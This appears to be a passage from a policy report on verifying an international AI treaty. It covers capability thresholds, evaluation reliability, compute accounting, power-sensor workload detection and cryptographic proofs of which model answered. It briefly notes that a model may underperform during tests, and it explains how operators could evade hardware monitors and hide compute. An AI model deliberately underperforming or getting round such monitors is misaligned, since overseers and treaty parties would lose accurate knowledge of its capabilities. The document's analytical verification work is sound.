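AISI also builds simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The table applies four possible treaty thresholds to the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

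| Possible threshold | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models | Does Kimi K3 cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own code on the target in any ExploitBench task | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | No |
| Gets halfway through the simulated network on average | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 | Yes |
| Completes the network at least once in ten attempts | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | Yes |
| Completes the network in at least half its attempts | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | No |

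The strongest American models cross all four lines, so they would exceed the limit whichever line was chosen. Kimi K3 crosses only two, so its status would depend on the choice, and a negotiator could defend any of the four. The result would also depend on the tasks used in testing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was far more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but that it produced no verified solution on the company's hardest set of problems.

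Evaluators can combine several tests into one scale to avoid relying on a single test. On CAISI's scale, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-rated model solves a task half the time, the higher-rated one should solve it about 91 percent of the time. Epoch AI has a similar index for hacking, the Cyber ECI. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest Cyber ECI score of any open-weight model.

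A treaty could set its limit as a score on such a scale. A system's score would still depend on which tasks the scale included, much as estimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests depended on the constants in a formula. CAISI's rating for Kimi K3 had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Some companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic explained its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons when it released the model Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

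Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document published with the model in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic still released the model, with extra safeguards against biological misuse. The threshold determines which precautions the company takes, so a mistaken judgment has less serious consequences than it would under a treaty that banned every model above the threshold.

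The judgment is also getting harder to make. For an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 "much less clear" than before and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the CB-2 decision rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1. The model failed to supply good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. Experts can reasonably make a decision this way, but a rival government could not repeat it by running a program and comparing scores.

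Anthropic has also changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer version applies only to a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording seems to raise the threshold. If a treaty partner reworded a limit like that, the other side would probably call it a breach.

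According to *Section 2* of hugobowne's notes on an earlier system card, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may well be better safety practice, but it moves away from the kind of line a treaty needs, one that both sides can apply and get the same answer.

### Why one model gets different scores

If a model succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts at a break-in, it has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The same formula applies to random checks on registered chips, with the share of missing chips in place of the chance of success in one attempt.

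| Chance in one attempt | In 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99% |

The last column matters to an attacker who needs only one success, if failures are cheap. They were cheap in AISI's tests, where one full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fifty runs would therefore cost about $4,250 with Claude or $60 with DeepSeek. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders. Repetition also helps only if the attempts are independent. A model that averages 5 percent over 100 tasks may solve the same five every time, in which case more attempts would not help it solve the other 95.

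A model's measured ability also depends on how much inference it is allowed. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of work for a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A treaty limit of eight hours would have allowed the model if it was tested with the smaller budget and banned it if it was tested with the larger one. Lyptus estimates that the achievable length doubles every 5.7 months, so the larger budget increased it by as much as about ten months of progress would.

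Testers use the term "elicitation" for trying to bring out the most a model can do. They can write better instructions, let the model run and debug its own code, connect it to hacking tools or train it further on similar tasks. They can also switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, as AISI and CAISI did with the American models they compared with Kimi K3. A model may also perform below its ability during a test.

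AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A treaty would make this problem worse. Companies normally want high scores to impress customers, but a state bound by a limit would want its own models to score badly, and the easiest way to get low scores is to test carelessly.

Comparisons between models seem to be more stable than the scores themselves. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. But a cap depends on the scores, because applying it means determining whether a model is above or below a fixed line.

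Some errors push scores up. If a model has seen the test questions in training, it may remember the answers without having the skill. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so the next generation of models may train on descriptions of them. Keeping questions secret avoids this, but then the other side cannot check that they are fair. Even published tests are often poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October and could verify only one. Three were flawed, and the other four came with too little information to judge.

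A test also becomes saturated once every new model scores close to 100 percent, after which it no longer shows which model is better. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that this has happened to Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own, which leaves the company relying on impressions. AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it has been building progressively harder tests since 2023. A saturated test can still be used to check a fixed limit, because a model that scores 99 percent has plainly crossed a line at 50. But the parties to a treaty could not add a stricter limit higher up without agreeing on a new test.

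Sampling error is easier to deal with. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model with a true rate of 5 percent would fail all ten attempts 60 percent of the time and look harmless. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. At $85 a run, that would cost about $25,000, a small sum for a government.

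### Removing one skill from a general model

If a treaty capped hacking ability, developers would need a way to keep a model under the cap without making it useless. Moonshot tried something like this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from both the text and the practice problems used in training, but kept the general programming material.

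The company then tested the filtered model on its own benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent.

Filtering therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth. Percentages understate the effect because scores bunch together near the top of a test. The unfiltered model had about 9.5 successes for every failure and the filtered model about 4.3, so filtering cut the odds of success by more than half. Even so, the filtered model outperformed its predecessor at hacking.

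The likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skills. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake, write code and correct it after an error message has much of the skill an attacker needs. Moonshot could have removed more, but a model that cannot find security flaws is also worse at fixing them. Lin raised the same difficulty about limiting cyber tools, which both spies and attackers use.

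Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Opus 5. thezvi writes that the company avoided training it on hacking tasks and that, unlike the larger Mythos 5, it could not chain many exploits together. Even so, its overall hacking ability was closer to Mythos 5's than to its predecessor's. thezvi expected this kind of restraint to delay such abilities only briefly. In September, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test that Anthropic reported.

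These cases suggest that filtering can slow the growth of one skill but probably can't hold it at a fixed level while the rest of the model improves. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is not a fixed limit, because it loosens whenever another company releases a stronger model. Filtering is also hard to enforce on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on the missing material.

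### Test scores and real-world effects

Even an accurate score is useful to a treaty only if it tracks the harm that a model could help someone do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly for biology. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, which together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

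All 153 participants could search the internet. Hong and colleagues also gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Those models already outperformed experts on several written biology tests. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the whole sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

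AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Only nine people finished the whole sequence, so the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

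The benefit looks much bigger when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A treaty threshold based on such a test would have overstated what the models of 2025 let beginners do in a laboratory. Later models are stronger, so the laboratory trial is better evidence of the weakness of written tests than of the risk today.

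Laboratory trials could calibrate the quicker tests, much as measurements at the nuclear test sites calibrated the seismic formulas. The calibration would not last as long, however, because the relationship between a written test and laboratory work may change with every generation of models, while the rock under Kazakhstan stays the same from one explosion to the next. The trial ended in August 2025, and stronger models were already in use when its results appeared in February 2026.

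The gap is probably smaller for hacking, since the test and the real attack both happen on computers. A gap remains because "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through the network that its builders deliberately included. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on real software by giving it security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases of Firefox, the model turned these fixes into working exploits that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so the result is weaker evidence of an ability to find unknown flaws, but it is much closer to actual harm than a benchmark score.

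### Who would run the tests?

The most modest proposal is for the United States and China to agree on how to test AI systems. Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, argues in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, published in The Indian Express, that common test methods could lead to an agreed threshold for offensive cyber ability. China's AI safety framework of September 2026 also supports cooperation on test methods.

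Reddy doubts that either state would then limit its own models, because both want AI that finds flaws and strengthens their cyber operations. He thinks thresholds are more likely to control access, so that users of a model above the threshold would have to prove who they are. This would not work for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see who runs them. Sharing the tests is also risky, because a detailed set of hacking tasks with good elicitation methods can serve as a guide to building a better hacking model.

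A stronger arrangement would have both governments test models jointly. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, so joint testing can be quick. But they belong to allied governments, and they were testing a model that Moonshot had offered to the public. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. To test the American models with safeguards off, they needed access that the public does not have, and a Chinese tester would presumably need the same. Neither government could test a model that the other kept secret, and each would need proof that the model it tested was the one in use.

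Outside testers can face tight limits even when a company invites them to test its model. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through an online connection. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The work concerned the model's ability to do AI research and was not meant to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

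Evaluators who work inside the company could learn more. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes another rule in the proposal, which would let the government block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

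This partly answers MIRI's objection, because evaluators who watch a training run can test checkpoints and give warning before the model is finished. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers already have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may tell readers what kinds of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removals.

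Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The evaluators may also lack independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the scheme is voluntary and that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group.

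OpenAI promised similar access in September and signed agreements with four outside groups in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the terms fall short of the promise. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

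Even a law like the one Amodei proposes would apply only to American companies. Under a treaty, Chinese evaluators would need comparable access in San Francisco and American ones in Beijing, including at any military laboratory that trains its own models. Amodei also proposes tighter protection of model weights and training methods against China, so he would be unlikely to accept Chinese inspectors having such access.

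## How could declared AI activity be checked?

Evaluators can test only the models they receive, and a chip register shows where chips are but not what they are used for. An operator with 10,000 declared chips and an approved model could still use those chips to train a forbidden model at night. To rule that out, inspectors have to compare the operator's account of its work with evidence of what the chips did.

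Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a detailed plan for this. Operators would confidentially declare the large groups of chips they own and what they used them for, including model weights, data and training code. Inspectors would then check four claims:

- The operator did the declared work as described. If it declares that a certain training run produced a certain model, that run really did produce it.
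- The declared work follows the rules. For example, the model scores below an agreed limit on a hacking test, or its training data contain no prohibited biological sequences.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large groups of undeclared chips, which means searching for hidden sites again.

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a false description of a training run, but only a 30 percent chance of noticing extra work on declared chips. Their chance of catching a well-informed cheater is about 30 percent, and improving the first check would not raise that chance.

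The plan covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. At 40 percent of full speed, 2,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months. Enforcing MIRI's lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require more precise checks. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation.

### Six layers of checking

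Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six layers. Any one layer, if complete, could check all four claims, so a state that used several would still have some protection if one failed.

| Layer | What inspectors could observe | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | A signed record of what each chip ran | Chips that can withstand a government's hackers, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design |
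| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable devices, and a method of matching the data to a declared job |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and good predictions of each job's power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know and choose to report | Evidence that staff would come forward |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between different people's accounts | Evidence that interviewers could recognise a prepared lie |
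| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants' reports and data from hacked networks | Evidence that other parties to the treaty could check |

The chip layer would give inspectors the fullest view. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with system software that an agreed authority has approved. That software could log the chip's activity and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip.

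A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have examined. A developer could supply its model's weights, and an inspector could supply secret test questions. Both would learn whether the model had passed, without the inspector seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. This could check the second claim, that declared work follows the rules. It is less suited to elicitation, because testers need to see the model's answers and try again, which exposes more of the developer's information.

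Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation. Anthropic has also sketched how the technology could protect users' data, but considers it too early to predict what designs will result. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers can break the current versions. Under a treaty, it would also matter who made the chip. China would have little reason to trust a record of American compliance signed by an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubt about records signed by Huawei's chips.

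Devices outside the chip avoid some of this problem because both sides can examine them before installation. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange the weight adjustments they calculate, so a big undeclared run would be hard to hide from the taps. Inspectors could fit some taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Somebody also has to analyse the copied data without taking it away. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small "trusted clusters" of chips, guarded by both sides, that would accept large amounts of confidential data and release only a short answer, such as "compliant".

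The other three layers rely on people and need no new technology, so states could use them first. How well they work depends mostly on how many people know about the violation. If each person who knew had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people who knew would have a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year, and one with ten would have about a 10 percent chance. A government would choose loyal staff, so the real chances could be lower. Training a large model in secret takes many people, but running a finished one may take only a few.

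### Adding up the computation

Compute accounting could check whether declared chips also did undeclared work. Inspectors would estimate how much computation the chips could have done and subtract the work they can confirm. The operator would then have to explain the rest. For a single training run, inspectors would base the estimate on the number of chips, their achievable speed and how long the run lasted.

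A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, the rate inspectors expect for the declared jobs, would perform about 10.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to 9.2 × 10²⁴, the operator has to explain the remaining 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is slightly more than MIRI's cap for a whole training run.

An honest operator might have a good explanation, such as repairs, restarts or chips waiting for data. The inspectors' estimate of 40 percent could also be wrong. The table shows the results for true figures between 35 and 45 percent.

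| Share of full speed achieved | Operations possible in 30 days | Left after the declared work |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Nothing |
| 40% | 10.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 45% | 11.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

The margin of error is therefore about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations either way, which is more than MIRI's cap. The same error would matter much less under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, because even an operator that could hide 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations every month would need more than three and a half years to reach it. The margin also grows with the number of chips, so the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide ten times as much.

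Systematic error is the main worry, as with the estimates of Soviet nuclear yields, because a wrong figure for the best achievable speed would distort every month's total in the same direction. Baker and colleagues list predicting that speed for a given job on a given cluster as an unsolved research problem.

### Re-running part of the work

The subtraction assumes that the declared jobs took 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An operator could overstate that figure to hide other work, so inspectors would rerun a random sample of the jobs on a trusted cluster. For a training run, the developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick an interval, load the weights saved at its start, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the weights saved at its end.

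Suppose the operator divides its 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations into 9,200 parts of 10²¹ each. If a tenth of the parts are false, re-running 29 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, as with random checks on registered chips. The re-runs would take a trusted cluster of 100 H100s about eight and a half days and repeat only 0.3 percent of the declared work.

If only 1 percent of the parts are false, the same 29 re-runs have a 25 percent chance of finding one. But at that rate the operator gains only 9.2 × 10²² operations a month, so it needs about 11 months to accumulate 10²⁴. By then, inspectors doing 29 re-runs a month would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false part. Cheating slowly therefore gains the operator little, provided that it must save its records before the inspectors choose which parts to re-run and cannot predict their choice.

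An honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Computers round the result of each calculation, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so small differences appear and can grow. Inspectors have to allow some tolerance, but they will accuse honest operators if it is too narrow and may accept altered work if it is too wide. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data designed to fool a re-run.

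Inference is easier to repeat in one respect, because a model writes its answer one token at a time but a checker who already has the answer can process all the tokens together. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes TOPLOC, a method that uses this shortcut. The operator stores a 258-byte summary of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens, and the checker recalculates the values and compares them with the summary. The checker needs the model's weights and the user's full prompt. An operator might allow their use inside a trusted cluster but not on a rival government's computers.

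### How much a power meter can reveal

Inspectors could check the total independently by measuring electricity use, because every operation takes energy and a meter on the power supply does not depend on the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tightly such a meter can limit hidden work if the operator tries to deceive the inspectors.

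The meter shows only the total energy, which is the sum of the energy for declared work, the energy for any hidden work, and overhead such as cooling. Energy per operation isn't constant, because it depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its voltage. Inspectors therefore know only a range for the honest part of the total, and hidden work can fit inside that range:

largest hidden work = (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

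In the example above, suppose the energy per declared operation could vary by 20 percent of the energy that a hidden operation needs. Ignoring overhead, the operator could then hide up to 0.2 × 9.2 × 10²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴, operations. The hidden work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and expressed them as shares of what the machine could do at full speed. The last column applies those shares to the 10,000 H100s in the example, but only as an illustration, because the H100's ranges may differ.

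| Case | Hidden work as a share of full capacity | Hidden operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, theoretical maximum | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Power readings alone, amount an operator could actually hide | At least 0.41 | At least 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Power readings with re-running and the strictest other conditions | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first figure can exceed 1 because the measure of capacity uses the declared number format, and chips run faster in some other formats. A meter alone is therefore a poor check on the amount of computation. Re-running the declared work makes the check much better, because inspectors can measure how much energy that work should take. But even in the best case, a single site could hide enough computation each month for one and a half of the largest training runs MIRI would permit.

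The calculation also assumes that the declared work happened, which a power meter cannot establish. Confirming this also requires re-running work on a trusted cluster, so the sensor layer depends on having one.

### Recognising undeclared work

Electrical readings may be better at identifying what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. Reading a prompt, writing an answer and training each use the chip's arithmetic units and memory differently, so the current it draws fluctuates differently too.

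Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it trained and ran 17 models. They used labelled recordings to build a program that recognises training. It was 97 percent accurate on families of models missing from those recordings. It detected between 48 and 88 percent of one kind of disguised training that was also missing from them, but a second test raised this to at least 98 percent.

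A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work, and inspectors may not think of every disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach of learning what the declared work looks like and flagging everything else.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200, which ran a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, which consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The statistical model scored each five-second window of current by how unusual it was. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold above which a window counted as suspicious. In continuous monitoring, a new window began every second, and an alarm started when three of five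 consecutive windows were suspicious.

The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

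Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours came from a single chip. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain, because the only alarm came during 8.35 hours in which the chip was idle. Kimpson recorded no false alarms during declared inference, but monitored less than half an hour of it on the test day. The true rate during inference could therefore be anywhere from zero to 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip, at 95 percent confidence, or up to 630,000 an hour across 100,000 chips.

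Because a large training run uses many chips at once, inspectors could look for alarms that coincide instead of investigating each one separately. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 190 a minute, so a hidden run that set off 1,000 chips in the same minute would stand out. This works only if false alarms are independent. A software update or a sudden change in demand could affect thousands of chips together and produce a similar burst. Kimpson did not test groups of chips or a sensor shared between several chips.

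An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work, which could be forbidden training or a scientific calculation that somebody forgot to declare. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in stages, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary pause of the cluster.

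The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings, which have to come from the operator's own chips. When the recordings left out a declared kind of work, the monitor usually raised almost constant alarms while that work ran, which at least showed that something was wrong. But with one incomplete reference, it missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. Training that took place while inspectors were recording the reference could also blind the monitor without raising an alarm.

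Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to see whether the monitor reacts. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem, because before they can compare a warhead with a template, they have to establish that the template is a real warhead. The reference recordings should also cover several days. With a reference that covered only about four minutes of one day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of ordinary answer-writing on other days.

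A commercial data centre would need a much larger reference, because it may serve dozens of models to customers whose demands change by the hour. The operator would have to declare every kind of work so that inspectors could record it. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with this variety, or against an operator who adjusts a disguise after studying the detector.

### Proving which model gave an answer

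Even a perfect sensor of this kind would not show which model was running. If two governments jointly tested and approved a model, each would want to know that the other was using that model and not a more dangerous one. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that uses cryptography to address this problem.

The operator first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to specific model weights without revealing them. After the model answers a request, the operator generates a proof that running the model with those weights on that request gives that answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, request, answer and proof can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If the answer came from different weights, the check fails. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance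 with rules on the pace of AI development.

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can then generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.8 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

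Generating the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with reading prompts. Reading usually takes less chip time per token than writing, so the ratio would probably be lower in a comparison with writing answers. If each H100 proved 110 tokens a second, a service that handled a trillion tokens a day would need about 105,000 of them to prove every token.

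A treaty could require proofs for only a random sample of answers. As with the chip checks, about 300 proofs would probably expose an operator that used the wrong model for 1 percent of its answers. Proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 7 to 10 percent to the work of processing the text. The operator would have to record its answers before it knew which ones the inspectors would choose.

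More fundamentally, FlashProve does not prove the calculation that AI services normally perform. It covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring token, while most services use floating-point numbers and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports that when the developers scored 192 stored answers from ordinary floating-point inference, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position.

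The two versions may still choose the same token most of the time. But if they chose differently for just 1 percent of tokens, more than 99 percent of 500-token answers would contain at least one difference, so an inspector who demanded an exact match would reject nearly every honest answer. The operator could switch its service to the whole-number version, which might mean replacing well-tuned software, or the inspector could accept small deviations and get a weaker guarantee.

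Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations, and works only with models that use a fraction of their weights for each token. The developers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they did not prove that the fast program used in practice follows the protocol exactly. The fast program agreed with a slower, Lean-based checker on every test.

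*Sable* (2026) also proves a whole-number version of the model, but its proofs would gradually reveal secret weights, so it suits open-weight models. Song leaves the ordinary floating-point service unchanged and proves random samples of its calculations, with a tolerance for rounding. At the default setting of 315 samples, an operator could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. Most of the complete proofs were for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

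These proofs also reveal little about the total amount of work. Song cites research showing that the committed weights can produce an answer with less computation than the model's size suggests. A proof about one answer also can't rule out a training run on nearby chips. FlashProve could help confirm that declared inference used the declared model, but inspectors would still need compute accounting to find other work. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that such proofs would also protect developers against employees or intruders who tamper with a model, which gives developers their own reason to adopt FlashProve.

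### From one chip to a data centre

All these experiments took place at laboratory scale. Kimpson's monitor and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier each worked on one chip. FlashProve handled a full-sized model, but only with short texts and in a form that ordinary services don't use. Confidential Computing is the most developed, because companies already sell chips that include it, but nobody has had to use them to convince a rival government.

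The evidence at data-centre scale comes from simulation. Kimpson describes related work in which a detector found training hidden within declared inference in simulated power readings for a whole data centre. Simulated readings can't show how closely real sensors, cooling systems and changing customer demand would match the simulation.

Network taps are at an earlier stage. Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the analysis as unsolved problems, along with tamper-proof server enclosures and trusted clusters that two rival states would both accept. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines several of these parts into one design and invites critics to look for flaws before anyone builds it. Baker and colleagues expect that, until this work advances, operators could get around the layers that depend on chips and devices, so verification would have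 to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

Two governments could try these methods at a single data centre, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried CORRTEX at each other's nuclear test sites. One side would run a mix of declared jobs and hidden training, and the other would try to find the training. They could then measure the detection and false-alarm rates for thousands of chips working together, which experiments on one chip cannot do.

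## Can rivals tell which of them is stronger?

Even if inspectors could confirm every chip and training run a state declared, rival governments would first have to agree on a limit for each side. They could choose equal limits or a fixed ratio, as in the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships. Either choice requires a comparison of the rivals' strength that both sides accept, and the side that is ahead will usually want a different limit from the side that is behind.

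Chips are the easiest case to quantify. Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling and ownership imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the five largest American owners had about 15.6 million, nearly eight times as many. The table applies four possible rules to these figures.

| Rule | Five American companies | China | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both stocks | 15.6 million | 2.0 million | China cannot catch up |
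| Washington ratio of 5 to 3, at the American level | 15.6 million | 9.4 million | China may grow nearly fivefold |
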